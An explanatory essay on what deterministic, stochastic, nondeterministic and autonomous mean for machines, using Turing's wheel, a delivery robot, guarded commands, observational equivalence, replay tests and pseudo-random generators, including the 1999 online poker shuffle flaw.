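# Deterministic, Stochastic and Open-Ended Autonomy in Engineered Systems

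## What do deterministic, stochastic, nondeterministic and autonomous mean when said of a machine?

Engineers call a machine deterministic when its present state and input allow only one next state. They call it stochastic when these fix only a probability distribution over next states, and nondeterministic when they give a set of possible next states without probabilities. An autonomous machine acts towards goals without step-by-step direction from outside. Philosophers and regulators use the same words because somebody has to predict what a machine will do, keep it within bounds, certify it and answer for the damage when it goes wrong. People often place these terms on a single scale that runs from deterministic through stochastic to autonomous.

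Whether such a scale makes sense depends on what each word means. The technical meanings are narrower than the everyday ones, and most come from the theory of computation, which mathematical logicians began in the 1930s.

### State, input and transition

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a machine simple enough to describe completely. A wheel turns 120 degrees once a second, so it has three resting positions. Someone outside can hold it still with a lever, and a lamp lights in only one of the positions.

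The position of the wheel is the machine's *state*: whatever there is about the machine now that bears on what it does next. The position of the lever is its *input*, which reaches it from outside. A step from one state to the next is a *transition*. Turing labelled the positions q1, q2 and q3 and put every transition into a table:

| | Wheel at q1 | Wheel at q2 | Wheel at q3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
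| Lever released | goes to q2 | goes to q3 | goes to q1 |
| Lever engaged | stays at q1 | stays at q2 | stays at q3 |

The lamp lights when the machine is in state q3. Turing conceded that no real machine has strictly discrete states, because everything moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between off and on, but for most purposes we can ignore them.

### Three kinds of transition rule

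The wheel's table is a function that gives exactly one next state for each state and input. This can be written s' = f(s, u), where s is the present state, u the input and s' the next state. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey of the formal languages engineers use to describe systems that change over time, defines a deterministic system this way and gives a light button as its example. When the light is off and someone presses the button, the only possible next state is light on. The starting state and the sequence of inputs therefore determine the entire run.

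A delivery robot reaches a junction in a corridor. Its state includes its location, its cargo and the contents of its memory. Its input is its sensor readings and any radio commands. The robot is deterministic if its programmers have given it a rule that always makes it turn left in this state with this input.

Suppose instead that the rule sends the robot left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The state s and input u now determine only a probability distribution over the next state s', written P(s'|s, u) and read as "the probability of s' given s and u". The robot is then stochastic.

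Or the rule may specify only that the robot goes left or right, with nothing about how often. Then there is a set of allowed next states, F(s, u) = {left, right}, and the robot is nondeterministic. It could alternate, go left for a year and then right for a year, or never go right, and still follow the rule.

Roboticists use both nondeterministic and probabilistic models, for different calculations. *Forward Projections and Backprojections*, a section of LaValle's robotics textbook (2020), covers how to work out where a robot could be several steps into a plan. The planner computes a set of possible states with a nondeterministic model, and a probability distribution over states with a probabilistic one. (The probabilistic version is usually called a Markov decision process, as in *Model Definition*, another section of the textbook.) If the 70/30 robot meets two such junctions in a row and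 makes a fresh draw at each, it goes left twice with probability 0.49, once each way with probability 0.42 and right twice with probability 0.09. For the either-way robot, the planner can only list the four possible routes, without assigning them probabilities.

A probabilistic model determines a nondeterministic one, but not the reverse. *Probabilistic Strategies* (2025), a paper on the theory of programming languages, defines for each probabilistic system a "support system" that keeps every outcome with nonzero probability and discards the probabilities. The result is a nondeterministic system. The 70/30 robot becomes the either-way robot, but so does a robot that goes left half the time or 99 times in 100, so the odds can't be recovered from the set of outcomes. The always-left robot is a limiting case of both models, with a probability of 1 on a single outcome in the first and a set with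 a single member in the second.

Missing probabilities can change what an engineer can guarantee. If the left-hand corridor leads to the delivery point and the right-hand one loops back to the same junction, the chance that the 70/30 robot is still circling after ten passes is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. That chance keeps shrinking toward zero, so the parcel arrives with probability 1. The either-way robot could turn right forever. Because its choices have no assigned probabilities, an engineer cannot dismiss that run as having probability zero, and so cannot guarantee the delivery.

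### Why nondeterministic does not mean random

A set without probabilities is sometimes a distribution that nobody has measured. But computer scientists also leave probabilities out for other reasons, for example because the designer does not care which option the machine takes.

*Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2022) discusses the best-known version of this idea, a small programming language that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed in 1975. Each command has a condition, called a guard. The machine may run any command whose guard is true, and if several are true, the language doesn't specify which to run. For example, a program to find the larger of two numbers x and y can have one command that gives x if x is at least y, and another that gives y if y is at least x. When the numbers are equal, either command may run, and the answer is the same. A programmer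 could write the junction in this style with two commands, "if the left corridor is clear, go left" and "if the right corridor is clear, go right". When both are clear, a robot that always goes left satisfies the program, and so does one that tosses a coin.

Dijkstra was slow to accept nondeterminacy. He had worked mostly on hardware that did little to check itself, where a program that behaved differently on a second run was a strong sign of a fault in the machine. By 1976 he regarded nondeterminacy as the normal situation. Apt and Olderog also found that in his notes of 1973 he first required the machine to pick among the open commands in "fair random order", so that it could not neglect one of them forever, and withdrew this a day later as a mistake. Under that requirement, a proof that a program finishes would have had to rely on the fairness of the picking, which he thought too tricky.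 He preferred programs in which every permitted step brings the end closer. By that standard, the fault in the circling robot is that its program permits the right turn at all.

Timing also leaves choices open. When two processes run in parallel and share memory, the result can depend on which gets there first, which the program text does not specify. *Modeling Time in Computing* gives the example of an arbiter, a component that receives two simultaneous requests for the same resource and arbitrarily grants one first. In the delivery robot, one process might handle the laser scanner while another exchanges messages with the lift, and the turn might depend on which process's message arrives first. An engineer could measure how often each arrives first, but figures from the test bench may not hold in a busy building, and a program that works under every order doesn't need them. Apt and Olderog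 show how to rewrite a parallel program as a single loop of guarded commands, and conclude that parallel programs and Dijkstra's language involve the same kind of nondeterminism.

In automata theory, "nondeterministic" has even less to do with chance. In 1959 Michael Rabin and Dana Scott described abstract machines that have several possible moves at a step, and they counted an input as accepted if at least one sequence of moves ends in success, even if others fail. They did this for convenience, because such a machine often needs far fewer states than a deterministic one that accepts the same inputs. Robert Floyd extended the idea to ordinary programs in 1967. One of his examples places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The program picks a row for each column, and any run that produces a clash fails, so the surviving runs are exactly the solutions. If the program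 picked each row by rolling a fair eight-sided die, it would succeed about once in 182,000 runs, because only 92 of some 16.8 million arrangements work. Floyd instead showed how to convert such a program into a deterministic one that tries the possibilities in order and backtracks from dead ends.

Theorists later called Rabin and Scott's nondeterminism *angelic*, because one good run is enough, and Dijkstra's *demonic*, because a program is correct only if every permitted run gives the right result. *Teaching Nondeterminism Through Programming* (Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar distinction for teachers between the nondeterminism of automata and an "operative" kind, in which all the open options are equally good. For the delivery robot, an engineer using the angelic reading asks whether some sequence of turns reaches the delivery point, and one using the demonic reading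 asks whether every sequence does. Neither question requires knowing how often the robot turns left.

Some programming languages have both nondeterministic and random choice. The language in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) has a separate symbol for each. The symbol for nondeterministic choice means that the machine runs either of two commands, arbitrarily, while the symbol for random choice means that it runs one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. A designer can therefore specify the probabilities at one point in a program and leave the choice open at the next, and anyone who checks the program has to treat the two differently.

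Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig follow this usage in their textbook on artificial intelligence. In a passage reproduced in Alex's Notes, a reader's notes on the book, they call a model stochastic if it deals explicitly with probabilities, and nondeterministic if it lists the possibilities without quantifying them. They add that some people treat the words as synonyms. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) use "stochastic" as Russell and Norvig do, but also call the physical world non-deterministic "to all intents and purposes", meaning only that actions have no single guaranteed effect. Philosophers may use "nondeterministic" more broadly, for a future whose options nobody has laid out beforehand, which is closer to "open-ended" than to the programming sense. Meanings also vary within computer science. *The Conceptual Development of Nondeterminism in Theoretical Computer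 Science* (2001), an Indiana University dissertation, identifies four intuitions behind the word, including a purely mathematical generalisation and a physical process, and argues that the present-day intuitions cannot be reconciled with the original ones. A reader therefore has to check whether an author means a list of options, a set of odds, or neither.

### Determinism and predictability

Determinism is a property of the rule a machine follows, but predictability also depends on how much of the machine an observer can see and how much she can calculate in the time she has.

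Turing compared his wheel with the universe as the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined it, in which the positions and velocities of all particles at one moment should suffice to predict every later state. Both are deterministic, but Turing thought prediction far more practical for the wheel. In the universe, a very small error at the start can have an overwhelming effect later. Turing's example was that displacing a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether a man dies in an avalanche a year later. With discrete-state machines, his name for devices like the wheel, reasonably accurate knowledge of the state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of the state any number of steps later, because the states are far enough apart to tell one from another. If someone does get the state wrong, even by one stored digit in a computer, the forecast may fail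 as badly as it would in Laplace's universe.

Even the wheel can be unpredictable to an observer who sees too little of it. Suppose she knows the table and knows that nobody is touching the lever, but can see only the lamp. If the lamp is dark, the wheel is at q1 or q2, and she cannot tell whether the lamp will be lit a second later. One reading later she knows the position, because the wheel is at q2 if the lamp is still dark and at q3 if it is lit. From then on she can forecast the lamp without error because she has more information, although the wheel's rule has not changed.

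Larger machines are hard to predict because of the amount of calculation required. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states, a number of some 50,000 digits, so writing out its table was impractical. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could originate nothing. Turing considered a version of this objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he did too little calculation to decide what to expect, or did it hurriedly and carelessly. This happened even though the machines followed fixed rules and he knew a good deal about them. He attributed the contrary view to the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

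A stochastic machine can still be easy to predict. If a robot turns left with probability 0.999, a prediction that it will turn left will seldom be wrong. An observer may also be unable to tell whether a machine is stochastic or deterministic. Turing described a computer with a random element, such as a die or an electronic equivalent, and noted that a deterministic machine can produce a similar effect by basing its choices on the digits of π.

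### Autonomy, weak and strong

Autonomy in the weak sense is the absence of step-by-step direction from outside, which is a separate matter from whether a machine is deterministic, stochastic or nondeterministic. An example of Turing's illustrates it well, though he used it to explain how a program repeats its instructions. A mother wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning on his way to school to see whether her shoes are ready. She can ask him each day, or she can put up a notice in the hall once, telling him to call for the shoes and to destroy the notice when he comes back with them. With the notice up, she doesn't need to give any more orders. A delivery robot that receives a parcel and a room number and works out its own route is autonomous in this sense, while a robot that a porter steers by remote control is not. Many machines fall in between, such as one that finds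 its own way along corridors but needs a porter's help at the lifts. Formal and official definitions differ on how much outside direction they allow.

Autonomy in the strong sense means choosing or making one's own goals. Tommy does not have it with regard to the shoes, and the delivery robot does not decide whether parcels are worth delivering. A machine can have more than minimal weak autonomy without having any of the strong kind. Turing expected that machines would soon observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their own programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". Such a machine revises its methods, possibly in ways its makers did not foresee, but its purpose may still be the one they gave it.

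Deterministic, stochastic and nondeterministic describe how a machine's next state gets fixed, and autonomous describes who or what directs the machine. People infer one from the other, though it is not obvious why the two should be related. Turing noted that some people describe the die-throwing computer as having free will, a phrase he would not use himself. A die in the delivery robot would affect which corridor it takes, but the same people would still give it its errands. In a 1937 passage that Apt and Olderog quote, Turing described "choice machines", whose present configuration only partly determines what they do next. When such a machine reaches an ambiguous configuration, it stops until an external operator makes an arbitrary choice. It is nondeterministic, and it needs outside direction exactly where its rule leaves something open. The always-left robot has no ambiguous configurations,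 and it can make its rounds all day without anyone's help.

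## Is a machine random in itself, or only under a given description?

The same hardware can count as deterministic or stochastic, depending on what the person describing it treats as input and how finely she describes its state. So the always-left robot and the 70/30 robot may not be different kinds of machine, though they look like it.

### Moving the chance into an input

We can give the 70/30 robot one more input, a number w between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The robot turns left if w is below 0.7 and right otherwise. Its new rule, s' = f(s, u, w), is deterministic, so the robot always turns left when w is 0.42. Someone who sees only the turns finds the same odds as before, so they cannot tell the new rule from the old one.

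Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, used this rewriting to search for good policies by scoring each one in a simulator. A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in a given situation. One of their test problems was learning to ride a bicycle. They assumed a simulator that takes its random numbers from the user instead of generating them, and they made those numbers part of the state. The simulated system starts with an endless list of random numbers and uses up one at each step (a finite list is enough for a run of limited length). Every transition is then deterministic, and the only randomness is in the starting state. Because every policy is tested on the same lists, none can score better than another just by getting luckier draws.

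Probability theorists call the general result the noise outsourcing theorem or the functional representation lemma. *Generative Modeling* (Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov, 2025) states it exactly. For any two random quantities X and Y, there is a function G and a random number Z, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X, such that the pair (X, Y) equals (X, G(X, Z)) with probability 1. For the robot, X is the present state and sensor input, Y is the next state and Z is w. The theorem requires only that X and Y take values in a standard Borel space, which covers ordinary numbers, lists of numbers and most other quantities used in statistics.

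The form of the extra input is a convention. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) uses a number drawn from a bell curve, and notes that any real-valued noise will work as long as no single value has positive probability. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) uses a set of random waiting times. In that version, the robot would carry two alarm clocks that ring at random, one at an average rate of 0.7 times a minute and the other at 0.3. It would go left if the faster clock rang first, which again has probability 0.7.

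Even with a single w, the function is not unique. A rule that sends the robot left when w is at least 0.3 gives the same odds as the original rule, but the two rules give opposite turns for 60 per cent of the values of w. Nobody can therefore work out from the odds alone what the robot would have done if w had been 0.1.

The theorem requires w to be random and does not specify where w comes from or whether anything determines it, so it does not show that every stochastic machine is in fact deterministic. Nareklishvili and colleagues call the theorem a statement of representation and existence. In a real machine, w may be a voltage on a wire or notation with no physical counterpart.

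Whether a system is called deterministic or stochastic depends on where someone draws its boundary. Suppose a robot has a noise source on its circuit board. An engineer who draws the boundary around the whole robot calls it stochastic. Her colleague, who is responsible only for the processor, treats the noise as an input and calls the processor deterministic, although the two agree about how the machine works. A deterministic robot can also be described as stochastic if the description leaves out an input. Suppose a robot turns left when its camera shows an empty lift lobby and right when the lobby is crowded. If the lobby is empty 70 per cent of the time, someone who leaves the camera out of the description would describe the robot as turning left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3.

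### Fair coin tosses from a fixed rule

Whether a machine counts as random also depends on how finely someone describes its state. Take a number x that is at least 0 and less than 1, double it, and drop any whole-number part. This is the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, which Nolland (2025) calls the Bernoulli map in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. The present x completely determines the next one.

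Suppose an observer can't read x and has only an instrument that shows 1 when x is at least ½ and 0 when x is smaller. If x starts at 0.3, she sees 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which are the first six binary digits of 0.3. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, and dropping the whole part removes the digit that has crossed the point. The instrument therefore shows the starting value one binary digit at a time.

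If someone draws the starting value uniformly, the chance that it begins with any particular three binary digits is 1/8, because the numbers that begin that way fill an eighth of the range. For n digits the chance is 1/2ⁿ, the same as for any particular sequence of n fair coin tosses, so the observer's record has exactly the statistics of coin tossing. (A rational number such as 0.3 produces a repeating record, but a uniform draw has zero probability of landing on a rational number.) All the randomness comes from the draw of the starting point. In this respect the map resembles Ng and Jordan's rewritten simulator, with x containing the whole list of random numbers.

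The map is also a standard example of chaos, in which nearby starting points soon lead to very different results. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ in measuring x doubles at every step. After 33 steps it is about 0.86, nearly the size of the whole range, and the forecast is useless. An instrument ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by only three or four steps.

Turing's discrete-state machines, which include digital computers, don't have this problem. A computer that stores x to 50 binary digits loses one digit at each step and reaches exactly 0 within 50 steps. The delivery robot's program therefore can't be chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, but its body can be, because voltages and the angle at which a wheel meets a door sill vary continuously.

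Suppose an analogue circuit in the robot holds x and doubles it between junctions, and the robot turns left when x is below 0.7. With a uniform start, it turns left 70 per cent of the time. But it turns left at two junctions in a row with probability 0.55, because starting values below 0.35 or from 0.5 to 0.7 produce two lefts. For the 70/30 robot, which makes a fresh draw each time, that probability was 0.49, so an observer who watched enough turns could tell the two apart. However, she could not distinguish the robot with the circuit from a stochastic robot whose odds depended in the right way on its earlier turns, because the two would match exactly.

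### When two models give the same predictions

The philosopher Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, examined when a deterministic system and a stochastic process are observationally equivalent, meaning that they have the same possible observations and every sequence of observations has the same probability in both. This requires a probability distribution over the deterministic system's states and an instrument that gives the same reading for different states. She considers the second requirement harmless, since the systems scientists study typically have infinitely many states and a scientist can distinguish only finitely many.

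For a wide class of deterministic systems, she proved that every instrument with finitely many readings, however fine, produces a record in which at least one reading leaves the next uncertain. The result does not depend on chaos. The class includes a point that moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, even though such a point always keeps its distance from its neighbours.

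The matching stochastic processes need not be contrived. Some deterministic systems produce coin tossing, the most random process. Werndl's main example is a particle that bounces among mirrors and keeps returning to a square. An observer who records only whether it returns to the left or the right half gets the statistics of a fair coin. Billiard balls that move among convex obstacles also have this kind of randomness, as do some simple models of population and weather. The discovery of several such systems, from the 1960s onwards, surprised mathematicians, who had long thought that no deterministic system used in science could be so random.

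A more precise instrument changes the kind of randomness without removing it. Suppose the observer of the doubling map can see which quarter of the range x is in. If x is in the second quarter, the next reading will be the third or the fourth, with probability ½ each. Successive readings are no longer independent, but each step still adds one random binary digit. With an instrument that shows twenty binary digits, she can predict all but the last digit of the next reading.

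Werndl proved general versions of both parts of this claim. Under mild assumptions, a sequence of independent draws cannot match a deterministic system at every level of accuracy. A Markov process, in which the odds for the next value depend only on the present one, can match a class of systems that includes the bouncing particle at every level of accuracy. Werndl (2011), in *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions*, extended the work to systems that change continuously, and concluded that when two models are equivalent, a difference in their probabilities is no reason to prefer one of them.

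Philosophers disagree about which model to prefer in such cases. Patrick Suppes thought both equally good. John Winnie preferred the deterministic model because it stays the same when the instrument improves, while each improvement may require a new stochastic model. Werndl rejects both views. She argues that the stochastic model is better if the phenomenon really is stochastic, even if the chance operates on a scale too small to observe, and the deterministic one is better otherwise. When nobody knows which kind of phenomenon it is, the choice depends on other evidence, such as what fundamental physics suggests. Engineered systems usually offer plenty of other evidence, since their circuit diagrams and source code are available to someone.

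### Is the chance in a coarse description real?

The observer of the doubling map gives probability ½ to each possible result of her next reading. That probability could be a fact about the system or an expression of her ignorance of x. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, argue that it can be a fact about the system at her level of description. Their example is the tent map, which is closely related to the doubling map and also produces fair coin tosses when an observer records only which half of the range the value is in.

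They call a history deterministic if, at every moment, what has happened so far allows only one continuation. At the fine level, each starting value in the tent map has one continuation. At the coarse level, histories are sequences of the letters A and B, and they branch because either letter can follow any sequence so far.

Their opponents, such as the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, reply that anyone with all the information about the past would give the next letter a probability of 0 or 1, so the ½ only measures what the observer doesn't know. List and Pivato call this a category mistake, because it mixes information from the fine level with a probability from the coarse one. Their own test gives the observer the complete history so far at her own level of description. If her probability then becomes 0 or 1, it reflected only her ignorance.

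Suppose a gambler has thrown two dice behind a screen. An onlooker's probability of 1/36 for a double one reflects ignorance, because the complete history of the dice already includes the result. Before the throw, a complete record of how the dice had landed would have left the probability at 1/36. The same distinction applies to the robot. If it has already turned behind a closed door, a porter's estimate of a 70 per cent chance that it went left reflects only what he doesn't know. For the next turn, the probability of left may still be 70 per cent even given a full log of past turns.

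The weak point in the argument is the ban on mixing levels. Someone can treat a coarse event such as "the next letter is A" as the set of all fine histories in which the next letter is A. The probability of that event, given the exact present state, is then well defined, and it is 0 or 1. List and Pivato acknowledge that other philosophers who defend higher-level chance define their probabilities on the fine histories. Whether the ½ counts as "chance" therefore depends partly on the choice of mathematical framework. Neither side disputes the ½ itself, and an engineer who has only the log of turns can do no better than use it.

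Nolland goes further, arguing that any body of evidence can be modelled both deterministically and indeterministically, so evidence alone can't settle whether the world is deterministic. The distinction may not even correspond to anything in the world. He recommends believing only in what the rival models share, which is the possible histories and their probabilities. But he also allows that finer observation can rule out previously equivalent models. Such observation may never settle the matter for the universe as a whole, but an engineer can often open a robot's case and check whether it contains a noise source.

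### What an observer can learn from outside

Someone who buys the robot second-hand without documentation can only observe its behaviour, which, as Turing's remark about the digits of π implies, may not reveal whether it has a random element. The robot could work through the digits of π, starting with 3.14159265358979, and turn left for 0 to 6 and right for 7 to 9. Its first fifteen turns would be five lefts, a right, five more lefts and four rights. Each of the ten digits makes up about a tenth of those computed so far, so in the long run the robot would look like one that turns at random with a 70% chance of going left. An observer would have no reason to suspect otherwise unless they thought of trying π, which would let them predict every turn.

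Later in the same paper, Turing answered the argument that people can't be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. He replied that we can't easily convince ourselves that there are no complete laws of behaviour, because the only way to find such laws is scientific observation, and we know of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough.

Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer as evidence that observing a machine may not reveal the laws of its behaviour. The program used only 1,000 of the computer's roughly 165,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He reasoned that if laws of behaviour were always discoverable, an observer should be able to do this in a reasonable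 time, "say a thousand years". At two seconds a reply, a thousand years would yield about 16 billion replies, covering only about one in 600,000 of the possible numbers.

A few dozen replies might in principle contain enough information to identify the program. If a unit of storage is one binary digit, as it is in Turing's measure of the machine's capacity, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such programs, and a sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 binary digits of information. The obstacle is that the observer would have to test an impossible number of candidates to find the right one. Designers of pseudo-random generators also rely on short rules being hard to discover.

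The observer may also find a deterministic rule too easily. Suppose she has logged 1,000 turns. She can list them in a table, "first visit left, second visit left, third visit right" and so on, and imagine a robot that counts its visits and looks up each turn. This robot is deterministic and fits the log perfectly, but she could invent a similar robot for any other finite log. Werndl describes an infinite version, in which every stochastic process has a deterministic counterpart whose states contain the entire sequence of outcomes, past and future. She calls it "a cheat" from a philosophical point of view, because it contains the answers from the start.

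The table is useless for prediction, because for every table that fits the first 1,000 turns and continues with a left, another fits them equally well and continues with a right. The stochastic explanation is just as hard to refute, since a robot that tosses a fair coin at every junction could produce any log, though each particular log of 1,000 turns has a tiny probability. The observer can reasonably prefer a short rule that keeps predicting new turns correctly to a table that needs a new entry for each turn. But failing to find a short rule does not show that none exists, as Turing's program illustrates.

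### The replay test

An observer who can intervene as well as watch has a better method, the replay test. She restores the machine to exactly the same state, gives it exactly the same inputs, and checks whether it does the same thing again. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to classify the computer models psychologists use to explain people's choices. A model is deterministic if it always makes the same decision given the same task history, and stochastic if it may not. They also distinguish the decision from the visible action, which may differ because of noise after the decision. A robot may decide to go left both times but skid on a wet floor once, so the tester should compare the motor commands as well as the robot's path.

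The test requires full access to the state and the inputs. For the robot, this means everything in its memory (including any stored random numbers), every sensor reading to the last digit, the order in which messages arrived from the lift, and perhaps the battery voltage and motor temperatures. In a simulator, this access can be fairly easy to get. Ng and Jordan point out that most computer simulators would be deterministic if they let the user supply the random numbers. They add that a physical simulation that someone resets to a chosen state does not readily allow this, since hardware has no list of random numbers that a user could copy out and feed back in.

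A passed replay is evidence of determinism, but its strength depends on which odds it is meant to rule out. If the 70/30 robot makes one run and then ten replays, all eleven turns will agree about 2 per cent of the time, so ten passes are strong evidence against 70/30 odds. But a robot that turns right once in a thousand visits would pass the same ten replays about 99 per cent of the time.

A replay can fail because of real chance or because the tester did not restore a hidden input that affected the turn, such as the motor's temperature or the exact time a message arrived. The same two explanations are possible when a language model gives different answers to the same prompt. Rewriting the rule as s' = f(s, u, w) doesn't show which is correct, because every stochastic rule can be written this way, whether or not anything in the machine corresponds to w.

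Chaos makes failures even harder to interpret. If the tester restores the x of the doubling map to within 10⁻¹⁰, the replay follows the original closely at first but no longer resembles it after about 33 steps, even though the rule is deterministic and she has left nothing out. Each additional decimal place of accuracy delays the divergence by three or four steps, whereas it would make no difference if the machine made a fresh random draw at every step. A regular delay is therefore good evidence of hidden detail in the state. It isn't proof, because Werndl's results imply that at any given level of accuracy some stochastic process would produce much the same record.

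The result also depends on where the engineer draws the robot's boundary. Suppose the robot gets w from a noise source, and she records each value as it arrives. If she plays the recording back during the replay, she is testing the robot without its noise source, and it passes. If she leaves the source running, she is testing the robot with it, and the robot may well fail.

The hardest case is a robot that gets w from a quantum measurement. On the standard interpretations of quantum mechanics, nothing fixes the result beforehand, so a failed replay would reveal real chance. But some interpretations are deterministic and predict the same statistics. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no theory can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics if its particles carry preset values that distant measurements can't influence. *Does Chance Hide Necessity?* (2014), a thesis on the ways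 around Bell's theorem, concludes that determinism remains a possible hypothesis, although many people think the theorem rules it out. It also concludes that the choice between determinism and chance is at best philosophical.

The thesis favours determinism, partly because some processes that look random, such as the random number generators in computer simulations, have turned out to be deterministic, so perhaps all are. This argument is weak because people built those generators to be deterministic. Rerunning the robot would not settle the matter, because even if a hidden quantity fixes each quantum result, no one has found a way to reset it to its earlier value. An engineer therefore has to expect a new w on each run.

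## Does a pseudo-random number generator make a machine stochastic?

A pseudo-random number generator (PRNG) does not make a machine stochastic in the strict sense, because it is a deterministic algorithm. It stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Building one into the delivery robot adds a number to its memory and a fixed rule for updating it, so the robot's state and input still determine its next state. If an engineer restores that number along with the rest of the memory, the robot passes the replay test.

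However, engineers routinely use PRNGs in machines they describe as stochastic. Replacing the PRNG with a physical source of random numbers would make no difference for many purposes, but a large difference for others.

### A generator small enough to work by hand

Take a whole number x from 0 to 15, multiply it by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16. This is the rule x → (5x + 3) mod 16. From the seed 7 we get 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. From 6 we get 33, which leaves 1. The full sequence is

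7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4

and the next number is 7, after which everything repeats.

The sequence must eventually repeat, because each number depends only on the one before it and there are only 16 possible numbers. The length of the repeating cycle is called the generator's period. Here it is 16, the longest possible, but a poor choice of constants can make it much shorter. If we multiply by 4 instead of 5, the sequence goes from 7 to 15 and stays at 15.

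Suppose the delivery robot turns left on the numbers 0 to 10 and right on 11 to 15. It then turns left 11 times in 16, or about 69 per cent of the time, the closest this generator can get to 70 per cent. Starting from 7, it makes four lefts, a right, two lefts, three rights, four lefts, a right and a left. Three rights in a row occur only once in each cycle, so an observer who knows the rule can forecast every later turn after seeing them.

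The seed sets where in its cycle the generator starts, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. This can cause trouble when several robots share a seed. Suppose two of them meet at a narrow door, and each draws a number to decide whether to go or wait. If they have drawn equally often, they will both go or both wait every time.

The sequence also alternates between odd and even numbers, which is easy to miss. A robot that turned left on odd numbers and right on even ones would simply alternate left and right turns. Someone who knows only that the modulus is 16 can work out the other constants from the three outputs 7, 6 and 1. The first change is −1 and the second is −5, so the multiplier is 5. The added constant is 3, because 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16.

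Commercial software has used the same design with larger numbers. The generator that came with Borland's compilers multiplies by 134,775,813, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³². It passes through all 4,294,967,296 possible values before it repeats, so a robot that used one number a minute would take more than 8,000 years to complete the cycle. A long period does not make a generator hard to predict, however. The Mersenne Twister, which Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura published in 1998, has a period of 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1, yet anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can calculate all the later ones.

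### The poker shuffle

A seed that is easy to guess is just as bad. In 1999, ASF Software, whose programs ran most online poker games, had published its shuffling code to show that the games were fair. A group of software security engineers read the code and found that a player could guess the seed and work out everyone else's cards. McGraw (1999) announced the flaw on a security mailing list that September in *Internet Gambling Exploit*, and *How we Learned to Cheat in Online Poker*, by Arkin, Hill and colleagues, explained the method.

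A deck of 52 cards has 52! orderings, or about 2²²⁶. ASF's program put the deck back in its original order before each shuffle and gave the generator a new 32-bit seed, so it could produce at most 2³² orderings (about 4.3 billion), or about one in every 2¹⁹⁴. The program used the number of milliseconds since midnight as the seed, which reduced the maximum to 86.4 million. The engineers cut this to about 200,000 by synchronising their clock with the server's.

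A cheat at the table then needed to know five cards: his own two and the first three dealt face up. Five cards in known positions can occur in about 312 million ways, so two of the 200,000 candidate shuffles were very unlikely to match the same five cards. The engineers' program tried the candidates until it found the match, then displayed every hand and the cards still to come. After finding one seed, the engineers could synchronise the clocks more closely and identify each later shuffle in under a second.

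A physical source of random numbers would have left no seed to find, but Arkin and colleagues still used a PRNG in their own method for a fair shuffle. They thought it unnecessary for a program to be able to produce all 52! orderings, because players will only ever see a minute fraction of them. The seed had to be one that players could not learn or find by trial. Each extra bit in the seed doubles the time needed to try every possibility. On a PC of the time, their program could try about 2 million seeds a minute, so it would take about a day and a half to try all 2³² values of a 32-bit seed, and a network of computers could finish within a game.

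The shuffle had two other faults that better random numbers would not have fixed. An off-by-one error meant that the 52nd card could never end up in the 52nd place. The program also swapped each card with one from almost anywhere in the deck, which makes some orderings more likely than others. With three cards, this method has 27 equally likely sequences of swaps but only six orderings. Since 27 is not divisible by 6, the orderings can't all be equally likely, even if the random numbers come from radioactive decay.

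### When is a generator good enough?

In the early 1980s cryptographers worked out a standard for generators that have to withstand such attacks. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali required that nobody who has seen the output so far can efficiently predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Andrew Yao required that no efficient test of any kind can tell the output from true random bits, and proved that a generator that meets the first requirement also meets the second. Yao's condition is

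|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

Here s is a seed of n bits, drawn at random with every value equally likely, and G(s) is the longer string that the generator makes from it. The string r has the same length as G(s) but comes from fair coin tosses. D is the test, a program that takes a string and outputs 1 to classify it as the generator's and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is the test's *advantage*, the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the generator's strings and for random ones. The advantage ranges from 0 for a test that ignores the string to 1 for a perfect test.

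The bound ε(n) must be negligible, meaning that as the seed length n grows, ε(n) eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of the form 1/nᵏ. This must hold for every efficient test, that is, every test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The small generator fails badly. A test can check whether each number after the first in a list equals five times the previous number plus three, mod 16. The generator's output always passes, while a list of eight random numbers passes with a probability of 1 in 16⁷, or about 1 in 268 million, so the advantage is very nearly 1.

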